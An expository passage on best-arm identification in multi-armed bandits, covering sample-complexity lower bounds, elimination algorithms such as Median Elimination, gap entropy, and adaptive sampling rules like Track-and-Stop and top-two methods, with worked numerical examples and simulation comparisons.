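Such a procedure has to distinguish the five-arm example from a second problem that is identical except that arm 2 has a mean just above 0.9. It must return arm 1 with probability at least 0.95 in the example and at most 0.05 in the second problem. The other four arms behave the same way in both, so only samples of arm 2 provide evidence. In the example, each of these samples adds kl(0.8, 0.9), or about 0.044, on average to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two problems, where kl is the function used in the likelihood-ratio test. For the answers to differ so much in probability, the expected total must be at least kl(0.95,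 0.05), or 2.65. The procedure therefore needs about 60 samples of arm 2 on average. In general, the expected number of samples of an inferior arm i is at least

kl(1−δ, δ) / kl(μ_i, μ_1).

Arms 3, 4 and 5 need at least 9, 5 and 3 samples by the same argument. Arm 1 needs at least 72, to rule out a mean just below 0.8. The minimums for all the arms total about 148. A typical run of successive elimination takes 9,737 samples with the union-bound radius and 3,150 with the normal mixture. No procedure is known to reach 148, because each arm's minimum is calculated against only one alternative at a time.

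For small δ, the numerator is close to ln(1/δ). When payoffs have a variance near 1/4, the denominator is about 2Δ_i², so the total is at least of order Σ Δ_i^(−2)·ln(1/δ). Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved the first general bound of this kind. In their simplest case, one arm has mean 1/2 + ε/2 and all the others have mean 1/2, but any of the others would become the best if its mean rose to 1/2 + ε. The proof has three steps:

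1. Suppose that a procedure samples some inferior arm i at most t* = ln(1/(4δ))/(100ε²) times on average. With probability above 1/4, it then samples arm i at most 4t* times, sees close to half 1s from it throughout, and returns the best arm.
2. Each run of this kind is at least 4δ times as probable in the problem where arm i has the higher mean. The procedure's choices depend only on what it has observed, so they have the same probabilities in both problems and cancel out of the ratio.
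3. Adding up these runs, the procedure fails to return arm i in the second problem with probability above δ, which contradicts its guarantee.

Their more general theorem covers arbitrary gaps and a tolerance ε. An arm more than ε below the best contributes 1/Δ_i² to the bound, and each arm within ε of the best, except one, contributes 1/ε². The theorem leaves out arms whose means are very low compared with the best arm's. Some exclusion is necessary for 0/1 payoffs, because the number of samples needed depends on the means as well as the gap. If two headlines have click rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the kl formula gives a minimum of only about 850 samples of the worse one at δ = 0.05, compared with about 13,000 if the rates are 0.50 and 0.49. The order Σ Δ_i^(−2)·ln(1/δ) is therefore unavoidable for normal payoffs of fixed variance, but not for every set of 0/1 payoffs.

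Mannor and Tsitsiklis also consider an experimenter who knows the list of means but not which arm has which. Finding an ε-optimal arm then takes on the order of (K + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples on average, compared with K·ln(1/δ)/ε² in the worst case without that knowledge. The experimenter can look for an arm that seems good enough and use the extra samples to confirm that one arm, without having to rule out each of the others at the full confidence level. The longest possible run still takes on the order of K·ln(1/δ)/ε² samples.

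### The extra cost of an unknown gap

The argument above compares two fixed problems, so it doesn't include the cost of discovering how large the gap is. R. H. Farrell showed in 1964 that this cost exists even with a single arm, when the task is to decide whether its mean is above or below a known value. As *lil' UCB* restates his theorem for normal payoffs of variance 1, let Δ be the distance from the known value and T the number of samples. If the error probability is at most δ for every nonzero Δ, then

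lim sup E[T] / (Δ^(−2)·ln ln(Δ^(−2))) ≥ 2 − 4δ as Δ → 0.

The extra ln ln(Δ^(−2)) factor comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, under which the sum of t payoffs has fluctuations of about √(2t ln ln t). A test that must work for arbitrarily small gaps Δ can't stop until the drift in that sum, tΔ, exceeds these fluctuations, which happens when t is about 2Δ^(−2)·ln ln(Δ^(−2)).

The factor ln ln(Δ^(−2)) is 1.5 for a gap of 0.1, 2.6 for a gap of 0.001 and 3.3 for a gap of one millionth. Over that range, Δ^(−2) grows ten-billion-fold, so the extra factor has little effect on most experiments.

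Farrell's bound is a limit superior, so it also guarantees only that some sequence of ever smaller gaps requires this many samples, not that every gap does. Chen and Li (2015), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, point out that an algorithm can take far fewer samples at infinitely many chosen gaps. It then has to take more at others, and they prove that gaps where it takes more occur in almost every interval between successive powers of e.

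### Why successive elimination pays for the number of arms

The sample bound for successive elimination has two logarithmic terms that these lower bounds lack, ln K and ln(1/Δ_i). Sampling in phases or using iterated-logarithm confidence intervals reduces ln(1/Δ_i) to ln ln(1/Δ_i), but the ln K term remains.

Jamieson and Nowak attribute the ln K factor to error in estimating the leader, the arm against which all others are compared for elimination. The leader has the highest of many noisy averages, so its average tends to be too high. If 100 arms all have mean 0.5, the highest average after 100 samples of each is typically about 0.63. With 10,000 arms, it is about 0.69. An arm chosen before sampling would have a typical error of only 0.05, regardless of the number of arms. After t samples of each arm, the error of the highest average is proportional to √(ln K / t), so keeping it below a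 fixed fraction of the gap takes a number of samples proportional to ln K.

Replacing ln(2K/δ) with ln(2/δ) would reduce the sample count only modestly. At δ = 0.05, the count would fall by a factor of 1.4 for five arms, 2.2 for 100 arms and 4.7 for a million. An algorithm that removes ln K is therefore worthwhile only if its other constants are small.

### Median Elimination

Even-Dar and colleagues remove ln K from the cost of finding an ε-optimal arm with an algorithm called Median Elimination. It needs no confidence intervals and drops half the arms in each round:

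1. Start with all K arms, ε₁ = ε/4 and δ₁ = δ/2.
2. In round ℓ, take (4/ε_ℓ²)·ln(3/δ_ℓ) new samples of each remaining arm.
3. Drop every arm whose empirical mean for that round is below the median.
4. If one arm is left, return it. Otherwise multiply ε_ℓ by 3/4, halve δ_ℓ and go back to step 2.

The algorithm may drop the best arm as long as a nearly equal one survives. In round ℓ, the highest mean among the remaining arms falls by at most ε_ℓ with probability at least 1 − δ_ℓ. The tolerances ε_ℓ are ε/4, 3ε/16, 9ε/64 and so on, which add up to ε, and the allowed failure probabilities δ_ℓ add up to δ. The arm returned at the end is therefore ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

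To see why a single round works, call an arm bad if its mean is more than ε_ℓ below that of the best remaining arm. The best arm's sample average falls more than ε_ℓ/2 below its mean with probability at most δ_ℓ/3. Otherwise, each bad arm has a higher sample average than the best arm with probability at most δ_ℓ/3, so the expected share of arms that are bad and beat the best arm is at most δ_ℓ/3. By Markov's inequality, this share reaches one half with probability at most 2δ_ℓ/3. If neither event occurs, the upper half contains the best arm or another arm within ε_ℓ of it.

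The number of arms, K, affects the probability of error much less in Median Elimination than in successive elimination. Using a union bound to ensure that no bad arm ever finishes ahead of the best one requires more samples per arm as K grows. Median Elimination allows many bad arms to finish ahead, as long as they are fewer than half of the arms.

The total number of samples also stays proportional to K. Each round has half as many arms as the last, while 1/ε_ℓ² grows by a factor of 16/9, so each round takes 8/9 as many samples as the last, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The total is of order K·ln(1/δ)/ε², which matches Mannor and Tsitsiklis's worst-case lower bound up to a constant.

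That constant is very large. With K = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first round takes 30,640 samples of each arm, or 3.06 million in all. The same paper's naive plan samples every arm (4/ε²)·ln(2K/δ) times, which takes about 332,000 samples in total. Median Elimination runs six more rounds, each taking slightly more samples in total than the first, and uses about 23 million samples overall, or 70 times as many as equal sampling. Both plans take twice as many samples as their proofs require, so correcting them would not change the comparison.

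Most of the extra samples come from dividing ε among the rounds. The first round uses a tolerance of ε/4, which multiplies the number of samples by 16, while removing K from the logarithm reduces it by a factor of only 1.7.

### Finding a steadier reference arm

Median Elimination can also help identify the single best arm. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, use it in exponential-gap elimination to choose the reference arm, instead of using the current leader. In round r, the algorithm sets a tolerance ε_r proportional to 2^(−r) and runs Median Elimination on the active arms to find one that is probably within about ε_r of the best. It then estimates the mean of each active arm and drops those whose estimates are clearly below the reference arm's.

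The reference arm's estimate comes from separate samples from those used to select it, so it isn't biased upwards as the leader's is. The best arm can be eliminated only if its own estimate is too low or the reference arm's is too high, and the probability of either event doesn't depend on K. A bad arm may survive a round by chance, but the next round tests it again at a finer resolution. Survival is unlikely enough that these extra rounds add little to the expected number of samples.

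An arm with gap Δ_i usually leaves by round log₂(1/Δ_i) or soon after. The rounds have to share the error probability δ, which adds a term of order ln ln(1/Δ_i) to the logarithm. The total is of order

Σ Δ_i^(−2)·( ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/Δ_i) ),

with no ln K. *lil' UCB* reaches the same order without Median Elimination by choosing which arm to sample one step at a time.

Jamieson and Nowak tested exponential-gap elimination in simulations with three patterns of means and a range of problem sizes, running each algorithm 50 times per setting. In one pattern, a single arm had mean 1/4 and all the others had mean 0. They also let exponential-gap elimination stop as soon as iterated-logarithm intervals separated one arm from the rest. Even so, it barely did better than uniform sampling with the same stopping rule, which Jamieson and Nowak attribute to the constants in Median Elimination. The best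 method overall has a theoretical bound that still contains ln K, and they conclude that the number of arms would have to be very large before removing that factor reduced the number of samples needed in practice.

### The smallest constant for an elimination algorithm

Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*, study how small the constant factor can be in the number of samples needed to find an ε-optimal arm. They calculate that equal sampling needs fewer samples than Median Elimination whenever there are fewer than 2^1500 arms.

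Their remedy is to drop nearly all the arms in the first round. After (2/ε²)·ln(1/δ) samples of each arm, the probability that an arm's average is too high by ε/2 or more is at most δ, by Hoeffding's inequality. If all the other arms are more than ε below the best, only about a fraction δ of them are likely to look good enough to compete with it. The algorithm therefore keeps the arms with the highest averages, slightly more than a fraction δ of the total. At δ = 0.05, this removes nearly 95 per cent of a very large set of arms.

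Later rounds can take more samples per arm without adding much to the total, because few arms remain. The second round takes twice as many samples of each arm as the first, the third takes three times as many, and so on. The probability of eliminating the best arm is then at most about δ in the first round, δ² in the second and δ³ in the third. Once few enough arms remain, the algorithm samples them equally to choose among them.

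This argument fails if many arms are close to the best, since they may displace it from the survivors. But a random set of arms is then likely to include one of these close arms, so the algorithm adds such a set to the survivors before the final comparison. With suitably adjusted error shares, the full procedure takes at most 18K·ln(1/δ)/ε² samples for any K and any δ up to 0.05.

For very large K and small δ, the number of samples a refined version needs approaches K·ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). Hoeffding's inequality requires the same number for one-sided estimates of K separate means to within ε, each with error probability δ. The refinement divides the tolerance ε unevenly between the best arm and the others. The proof allows the best arm's average to be too low by almost ε, because that one error must have probability below δ. It allows the other averages to be too high by only a small part of ε.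 They exceed this smaller allowance more often, but those errors matter only if they occur in many arms at once.

Hassidim and colleagues prove that no elimination algorithm can do better than this limit when K is large and ε and δ are small. Their result covers only procedures that sample all active arms equally and never bring back a dropped arm, so a more flexible procedure might need fewer samples.

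The proof guarantees a sample count within a factor of two of the limit only when δ is below about 10^(−512) and there are more than 1/δ arms, conditions far from any practical experiment. The simpler version with the constant 18 is usable at ordinary sizes, but it switches to equal sampling when there are fewer than 100,000 arms or fewer than 1/δ⁴, which is 160,000 at δ = 0.05.

The table gives the total number of samples divided by K, for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The figure for successive elimination uses the union-bound radius and assumes that the algorithm eliminates no arm before it reaches the tolerance and stops.

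| Procedure | 100 arms | 1,000,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling, as printed by Even-Dar and colleagues | 3,320 | 7,000 |
| Equal sampling, as used by Hassidim and colleagues | 1,520 | 3,360 |
| Successive elimination, latest possible stop | 5,180 | 7,150 |
| Median Elimination | 233,000 | 466,000 |
| Hassidim and colleagues' algorithm, guaranteed maximum | 1,520 (equal sampling) | 5,390 |

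Even with a million arms, the new algorithm's guaranteed maximum number of samples is higher than the number well-tuned equal sampling needs. At δ = 0.05, the guaranteed maximum is lower only above about 26 billion arms, although actual runs may need fewer samples than the maximum. Successive elimination can still need fewer samples than equal sampling when many arms are clearly poor, but that gain does not come from removing ln K.

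### Matching the cost to each set of gaps

Chen and Li showed that the ln ln(1/Δ_i) term is not necessary for every arm, contrary to what *lil' UCB* had inferred from Farrell's theorem when it described its own bound as optimal up to a constant. For example, if one arm is best and all the others trail it by the same unknown gap, the procedure needs to discover the size of the gap only once and can then use it to eliminate every other arm.

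Chen and Li's algorithm modifies exponential-gap elimination, which they consider too aggressive because it tries to eliminate arms in every round. Their version first tests whether a substantial share of the arms can be eliminated, and otherwise waits until it can distinguish smaller gaps. A round that eliminates nothing can't lose the best arm, so it needs no share of δ for elimination. In the resulting bound, each arm's additional term is at most ln ln K, and the full ln ln(1/Δ) appears only for the arm closest to the best. They also proved that for large K some problems need on the order of H·ln ln K samples, where H = Σ Δ_i^(−2).

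To describe the cost for each set of gaps, Chen and Li introduced a quantity called gap entropy. It groups the inferior arms by the size of their gaps, with each group covering a factor of two. Let H_r be the part of H that comes from group r and p_r = H_r/H its share. The gap entropy is

Ent = Σ p_r·ln(1/p_r),

which is zero if all the gaps are of similar size and ln d if d groups contribute equally.

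The entropy arises from dividing the error probability among the groups. If group r receives a share δ_r, eliminating its arms costs about H_r·ln(1/δ_r). Choosing the shares to minimise the total gives δ_r = δp_r, so the groups that need the most samples receive the largest error shares. The minimum is

H·( ln(1/δ) + Ent ).

In the five-arm example, arm 2 accounts for 83 per cent of H, arms 3 and 4 together for 14 per cent and arm 5 for 2 per cent. The gap entropy is about 0.52, compared with 3.0 for ln(1/δ), so the spread of gaps adds about 17 per cent to the sample count the formula gives. The increase is larger when easy arms greatly outnumber hard ones. Suppose 256 arms have a gap of 1/2, 64 a gap of 1/4, 16 a gap of 1/8, 4 a gap of 1/16 and one a gap of 1/32. The five groups contribute equally to H, so the entropy is ln 5, or about 1.6, and the formula gives a sample count 54 per cent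 higher than if the same H came from gaps at a single scale.

Chen and Li (2016) conjectured in *Open Problem* that this formula gives the right order for every set of gaps, and that a single algorithm could achieve it for all of them with only Δ^(−2)·ln ln(1/Δ) additional samples for the closest rival. *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (Chen, Li and Qiao, 2016) came close to proving this. Its algorithm needed more samples for the closest rival, by a factor polylogarithmic in K and 1/δ. Its lower bound required every gap to be a power of 1/2 and covered only algorithms that never need more samples after an inferior arm is removed.

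*A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture* (Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto, 2026) and *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (Yao, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) proved both conjectures in September 2026. Yao and colleagues also checked their main theorems with the proof assistant Lean. The lower bound applies to normal payoffs with variance 1 and δ below 0.1. It averages over all orders of the arms, so a procedure can't gain by guessing which label belongs to the best arm.

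The proof of the lower bound shows why no procedure can eliminate arms quickly at every gap size. Eliminating an arm with a gap near 2^(−r) takes on the order of 4^r samples. A procedure that does this quickly has an appreciable probability of stopping after a similar number of samples in a reference problem where that arm is tied for best. But in any one run of the reference problem, the tied arm's sample count can match only one of several widely separated values of 4^r, so the probabilities for those values add up to at most 1. This limits the number of gap sizes at which the procedure can be quick.

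The algorithm Aronow and colleagues use for the upper bound does not need the gaps as input. It runs in stages, each with a hundred times the budget of the last. Within a stage, each elimination gets a share of the allowed error probability in proportion to how much of the budget it is expected to use. If a stage fails, the algorithm starts again with all the arms.

The number of samples needed is therefore known only up to a constant factor for every set of gaps. Yao and colleagues prove that any procedure needs at least one fifth of H·(ln(1/δ) + Ent) samples. The constants in their upper bound are large, and they did not try to reduce them. More precise results exist for fixed means as δ shrinks towards zero. The entropy then becomes negligible compared with ln(1/δ), and the exact constant depends on how the procedure divides its samples among the arms.

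## Choosing which remaining option to sample next

Successive elimination samples the surviving arms in rotation (round-robin). Other rules use all the payoffs so far to decide which arm to sample next. In the five-arm example, even the best possible division of samples among the arms needs only about 7 per cent fewer samples than rotation with the same stopping test. The choice of stopping threshold matters far more. A better sampling rule helps most when the leader has many close rivals, or when samples of one arm carry information about others.

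The table sets out five rules. The leader's rivals are all the other arms.

| Rule | Next sample | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin elimination | Each active arm in turn | One arm is left |
| UCB | The arm whose interval has the highest upper end | The leader's interval lies above all the others, or one arm has far more samples than the rest together |
| LUCB | The leader, then the rival with the highest upper end | The leader's interval lies above all the others |
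| Track-and-Stop | The arm furthest behind its computed share | The likelihood-ratio test separates the leader from every rival |
| Top-two | The leader or its strongest challenger, by the toss of a coin | The likelihood-ratio test separates the leader from every rival |

### Following the highest upper end

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. An arm can have a high upper bound because its rewards have been high or because it has few samples, so the rule returns to rarely sampled arms without taking many samples from poor ones. It was originally designed to keep regret low.

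When UCB is used to identify the best arm, the separation test hardly ever succeeds. Sampling an arm usually lowers the upper end of its interval, so UCB keeps the upper ends of all the arms roughly level, and the leader's lower end stays below its rivals' upper ends. Jamieson and Nowak avoid this by using wider intervals for sampling than for stopping.

Suppose the sampling intervals are twice as wide as the stopping intervals. If the empirical means are exact and the radii shrink in proportion to 1/√n, a race between two arms ends when the leader's stopping radius is a quarter of the gap between the means and the rival's is three quarters. The leader has nine times as many samples as the rival. The race takes 2.2 times as many samples in total as equal sampling would, although the worse arm gets fewer than half as many.

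The uneven sample counts provide a second stopping test. On the good event, this version of UCB samples an inferior arm only while three times that arm's radius is at least the best arm's radius, so an inferior arm never has more than about nine times as many samples as the best arm. The algorithm can therefore stop once one arm has more than that multiple of the other arms' combined samples, because that arm must be the best.

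### The leader and its strongest challenger

LUCB (lower and upper confidence bounds) takes two samples per round, one from the leader and one from the rival whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. These are the two arms whose intervals prevent the procedure from stopping. With only two arms, LUCB samples them equally, which is close to the best plan when their variances are similar.

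In the five-arm example, LUCB would need about 6 per cent fewer samples than elimination if both used the same separate intervals and the empirical means were exact. LUCB gives half of all its samples to arm 1 and divides the rest among the other four arms so that the upper ends of their intervals stay equal. Under either rule, nearly all the samples go to arms 1 and 2.

Jamieson and Nowak compared the rules in two sets of simulations. The first used six arms with means of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, normally distributed payoffs with variance 1/4, and a δ of 0.1. Over 5,000 trials, they recorded how often each rule sampled each arm over time. UCB and LUCB soon sampled the best arm much more often than the second best, whereas under elimination the best arm stood out in the sample counts only late in the run. This delay mainly hurts someone who earns payoffs during the experiment.

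The second set, which included the test of exponential-gap elimination in the previous section, compared stopping times. An LUCB rule with iterated-logarithm intervals did best overall, but a UCB rule seemed best with one good arm among very many poor ones. Elimination and LUCB also did substantially better with iterated-logarithm intervals than in their original versions.

The size of LUCB's advantage over elimination is uncertain because the paper defines its elimination rule with a radius twice as large as the one in the proof. If the simulations followed the definition, elimination took about four times as many samples as it needed.

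### The best way to divide the samples

None of the rules so far calculates how many samples each arm should have. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, derived the ideal shares from a lower bound. For any procedure with error probability at most δ on every problem with a single best arm, the expected number of samples τ satisfies

E[τ] ≥ T*·kl(δ, 1−δ), where 1/T* = max over w of min over λ of Σ w_i·d(μ_i, λ_i).

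Here w_i is the share of samples that goes to arm i, and λ is any alternative list of means with a different best arm. The function d(μ_i, λ_i) is the average evidence against λ from one sample of arm i, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. It equals kl(μ_i, λ_i) for 0/1 payoffs and (μ_i − λ_i)²/(2σ²) for normal payoffs of variance σ². The minimum corresponds to the alternative that is hardest to rule out for given shares, and the maximum corresponds to the shares that make the hardest alternative as easy as possible to rule out. The factor kl(δ, 1−δ) is at least ln(1/(2.4δ)).

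With two normal arms, the hardest alternative moves both means to a common value between them. If the arms get shares w and 1−w, the evidence per sample is w(1−w)Δ²/(2σ²). Equal shares maximise this at Δ²/(8σ²), so any reliable procedure needs at least

(8σ²/Δ²)·ln(1/(2.4δ))

samples on average.

Now suppose one arm leads K−1 equally bad rivals by Δ. The leader gets share w and each rival gets v = (1−w)/(K−1). The evidence per sample against any one rival is Δ²/(2σ²) divided by (1/w + 1/v). The sum 1/w + 1/v is smallest when w = 1/(1+√(K−1)), which gives

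T* = 2σ²(1+√(K−1))²/Δ².

Each comparison involves the leader, so the leader should have √(K−1) times as many samples as each rival. Under equal sampling, 1/w + 1/v is 2K, and the constant becomes 4Kσ²/Δ². Equal sampling therefore needs 11 per cent more samples than the optimum with five arms and 67 per cent more with a hundred, but always less than twice the optimum.

For normal arms with unequal gaps, the shares come from a single equation. *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (2026) writes it as

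Σ ( z/(Δ_i² − z) )² = 1,

where the sum runs over the rivals and z is smaller than every Δ_i². Rival i should then have z/(Δ_i² − z) times the leader's share w₁, and T* = 2σ²/(z·w₁). A computer can find z by bisection.

In the five-arm example with 0/1 payoffs, T* is about 107, so at δ = 0.05 the bound is about 283 samples. The ideal shares are 49, 45, 3, 2 and 1 per cent, or about 139, 126, 9, 6 and 3 samples. The simpler bound in the previous section totalled 148 because it changed one mean at a time. An alternative that moves the means of the two best arms to about 0.85 fits the data better, so ruling it out takes about twice as many samples of each.

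Sampling all five arms equally until the end would need at least 2.3 times as many samples as the optimum. This exceeds the limit of two, which applies only when all the rivals are equally bad. With twenty more arms like arm 5, the factor would be about ten. Elimination avoids most of these extra samples by dropping the poor arms early.

### Tracking the ideal shares

Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop algorithm estimates the ideal shares from the payoffs seen so far. After t samples, it chooses the next arm as follows:

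1. If any arm has fewer than √t − K/2 samples, sample the arm with the fewest.
2. Otherwise, compute the ideal shares as if the empirical means were the true means, and sample the arm whose count is furthest below its share of t.
3. Stop and return the leader once the log-likelihood ratio between it and every rival exceeds ln(2t(K−1)/δ).

Without the first step, a run of bad payoffs could leave a good arm with such a small share of the samples that the algorithm never corrects its mistake. If the second and third arms are tied, a version without this step may never stop. The threshold in the third step has a proven guarantee for 0/1 payoffs under any sampling rule, so elimination can use it too.

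As δ shrinks towards zero, the expected number of samples divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T*, the smallest possible value. Elimination can't reach this limit in general, because it samples the last two arms equally. For means of 0.9 and 0.8, the ideal division is 52 to 48, so the loss from equal sampling is small. But Yao and colleagues point out that optimality in this limit doesn't bound the extra samples needed to learn unknown gaps at a moderate δ.

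Garivier and Kaufmann tested the algorithm at δ = 0.1 on two problems with 0/1 payoffs, averaging over 3,000 runs. The options had means of 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4 in the first problem, and 0.3, 0.21, 0.2, 0.19 and 0.18 in the second. In the table, "racing" refers to round-robin elimination.

| Method | Average samples, first problem | Average samples, second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Track-and-Stop | 4,052 | 1,406 |
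| Racing with the likelihood-ratio test | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| LUCB with separate intervals | 8,437 | 2,716 |
| Racing with separate intervals | 9,590 | 3,334 |

In the first problem, changing the test cut the number of samples racing needed by more than half, while changing the sampling rule as well saved only another 10 per cent. In the second problem, racing with the better test still needed more than twice as many samples as Track-and-Stop. Garivier and Kaufmann attribute this to racing sampling the last two arms equally, but that explains only a small part of the difference. With exact means and the same threshold, racing should need about 14 per cent more samples than the optimum in this problem. The same calculation for the first problem gives 11 per cent, which matches the simulation.

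### Top-two rules

Top-two rules avoid computing the ideal shares. They toss a coin in each round and sample the leader with probability β or a challenger with probability 1−β. Daniel Russo introduced them in a Bayesian form in 2016. Nguyen and Dam (2026), in *Sharp Non-Asymptotic Analysis of the Penalized Challenger in β-EB-TCI for Bernoulli Bandits*, study a version for 0/1 payoffs. Its challenger is the rival with the smallest value of

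log-likelihood ratio against the leader + ln(number of samples of the rival).

The first term selects the rival with the weakest evidence against it, and the second favours rivals with few samples. The algorithm stops when the log-likelihood ratio against every rival exceeds ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(1+t/2) + 2 + ln(K−1).

With this choice of challenger, the leader's share of the samples settles at β, and the rivals gradually come to divide the rest in the best way for that β. As *Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy* (2025) explains, a rival that already has more than its proper share won't be the next challenger, so the others catch up.

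A fixed β can be far from the leader's ideal share of samples. With β = 1/2 and K−1 equally bad normal rivals, 1/w + 1/v is again 2K, so the top-two rule has the same leading constant as equal sampling. With K = 100, the leader's ideal share is about 9 per cent. Equal sampling gives it 1 per cent and the top-two rule gives it 50 per cent, and both need 67 per cent more samples than the optimal allocation. In the five-arm example, β = 1/2 is almost exactly the ideal share.

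Nguyen and Dam prove bounds with the correct leading constant for each β and δ, but they don't optimise the remaining terms. In their simulations, the average stopping time was close to the first t at which t divided by the best possible T for that β exceeds the stopping threshold. Across 45 settings of a version with forced exploration, the two differed by at most 3.9 per cent.

The term that favours rivals with few samples shortened runs considerably. With one mean of 0.6 and three of 0.56, at δ = 10⁻⁸, the average run took about 105,600 samples with the term and at least 188,000 without it. One in eight of the runs without the term reached the limit of 700,000 samples without an answer. Forced exploration made little difference in this problem and used less than 0.01 per cent of the samples.

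Changing the coin can also reduce regret. If only regret mattered, an algorithm could sample the best arm freely, because those samples lose nothing. Yang, Tan and Jin (2024), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, prove that a reliable procedure must lose at least

kl(δ, 1−δ)·Σ Δ_i/kl(μ_i, μ_1)

on average before it stops. In the five-arm example this is about 12, while 283 samples in the ideal shares would lose about 19. Yang and colleagues also prove that any procedure reaching the regret limit as δ shrinks must use more than order ln(1/δ) samples.

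Their own algorithm picks two candidates. The first has the highest upper end under a confidence bound that doesn't depend on δ, and the second has the highest upper end under a wider bound that does. The algorithm flips a coin to choose which candidate to sample, and stops when the first candidate's lower end exceeds the second's upper end, using the wider bound for both. The coin is fair for any δ above about 0.0006, so at δ = 0.05 the algorithm samples both candidates equally often. Below that threshold, the coin favours the first candidate more as δ shrinks, but the bias grows very slowly.

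Top-two rules designed for fixed confidence are a poor choice for a fixed budget. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) finds that their error probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the budget grows, whereas the error probability of methods designed for a fixed budget falls exponentially.

### Why real runs exceed the lower bound

The stopping threshold accounts for most of the samples beyond the lower bound. The table gives total samples for the five-arm example at δ = 0.05, assuming exact means. For rules that track or settle on shares, the totals exclude the early samples needed to find those shares.

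| Procedure | Total samples |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 283 |
| Ideal shares, Garivier and Kaufmann's threshold | 1,310 |
| Round-robin elimination, same test and threshold | 1,400 |
| Top-two with β = 1/2, Nguyen and Dam's threshold | 2,180 |
| Round-robin elimination, separate normal-mixture intervals | 3,150 |
| Round-robin elimination, separate union-bound intervals | 9,737 |

The top-two rule takes more samples than elimination here only because its threshold is higher. Garivier and Kaufmann's threshold works with any sampling rule for 0/1 payoffs, so the top-two rule could use it and also finish after about 1,310 samples. Someone already running an elimination procedure would therefore gain much more from a sharper test than from a new sampling rule.

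*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) found the same pattern in simulations built on real data. One problem was to find the most accurate of 34 image classifiers, and another was to find the best of 11 language models on a set of exam questions. With δ = 0.1 and Garivier and Kaufmann's threshold, Track-and-Stop and a top-two rule took 9 to 15 times as many samples as the lower bound. Plain round-robin sampling took 11 to 88 times as many across the settings tested, and most of its excess came from dividing samples poorly among the options.

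Balsubramani measured the excess in units of evidence (the log-likelihood ratio). The lower bound requires 1.8 units against the hardest alternative at δ = 0.1, and 13.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶. With Garivier and Kaufmann's threshold or similar ones, the adaptive rules collected 14 to 22 units more than required at both levels. The excess is therefore large relative to the requirement at ordinary error levels and becomes less important only when δ is extremely small. A commonly used lower threshold removed most of the excess, and error rates stayed below δ in these simulations, but nobody has proved that this threshold is safe for every problem.

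Forced exploration can also waste many samples when a problem is easy but has many arms. In simulations based on a trial of 22 oat varieties, T* was only 48 plots. Track-and-Stop's minimum of √t − K/2 samples per arm used 20 to 35 per cent of the plots, mostly on varieties it could have ignored. The top-two rule and a version of LUCB have no such minimum, and their average shares were within 4 and 17 per cent of the optimum, respectively. On the two model-comparison problems, which needed far more samples, the minimum used less than 4 per cent of the samples.

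Near-ties can also keep Track-and-Stop from finishing. In a search for the best three image classifiers, two models were tied just below third place. Track-and-Stop's computed sampling shares went almost entirely to these two models, and 7 of 200 runs hit the sample limit. The LUCB version finished every run.

### Elimination within an adaptive rule

An adaptive rule can choose samples one at a time and still eliminate rivals. Tirinzoni and Degenne's algorithm keeps a list of remaining rivals for each possible leader. After every sample, it checks the current leader's list and permanently deletes any rival for which the evidence exceeds the threshold. It stops when the current leader's list is empty.

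With the same samples and threshold, this rule stops no later than the usual test, which requires the evidence against every rival to exceed the threshold at the same time. When that happens, the algorithm deletes any rivals still on the leader's list. It may stop earlier because deletions are permanent.

Elimination's advantage in expected samples vanishes relative to ln(1/δ) as δ goes to zero, if the sampling rule closely tracks the ideal shares. Such a rule is designed to rule out the hardest alternatives together, so once random fluctuations are small compared with the threshold, the last elimination comes at almost the same time as the usual stop. Tirinzoni and Degenne observed this in simulations, where the ratio of the two stopping times approached one as δ shrank.

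Elimination can save more samples when the algorithm also uses it to choose what to sample. A version of Track-and-Stop can leave deleted rivals out of its calculation of the ideal shares and concentrate on those still in doubt. But if it deletes the true alternative, it may then stop collecting the samples it needs and never finish. Such a mistake is unlikely, but the guarantee requires the algorithm to stop with probability 1.

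Tirinzoni and Degenne therefore use separate lists for sampling and reset them at sample counts that are each the square of the one before, such as 16, 256 and 65,536. A reset restores wrongly deleted rivals. It also keeps the thresholds used for the current deletions within a constant factor of one another, which the proof requires. At each reset, the algorithm still uses the deletions made since the previous reset, to avoid losing too much information. The stopping lists need no resets, because δ already accounts for their errors.

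They also tested a variant that updates the lists of all possible leaders after every sample. It deleted some rivals sooner but never stopped earlier in their experiments, and it took more computation.

### When one arm is informative about others

With linear payoffs, each arm has a known list of d features, and its mean is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every arm. A shop might describe products by price, size and colour, and assume that each feature has the same effect on sales for every product. Each sale then helps the shop estimate the weights, which it can use to estimate the means of products it has never displayed. If the assumption is wrong, the estimates can be wrong too.

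This can make the ideal sampling plan very different from rotation. In Tirinzoni and Degenne's example with two features, arm 1 has features (1, 0) and arm 2 has (0, 1). The unknown weights are 1 and 1−ε, so the two arms' means are also 1 and 1−ε. All the other arms have negative features and means of at most 0. The ideal plan splits its samples equally between arms 1 and 2 and never samples the others. Separating arms 1 and 2 takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, but the same samples show much sooner that the other arms are worse.

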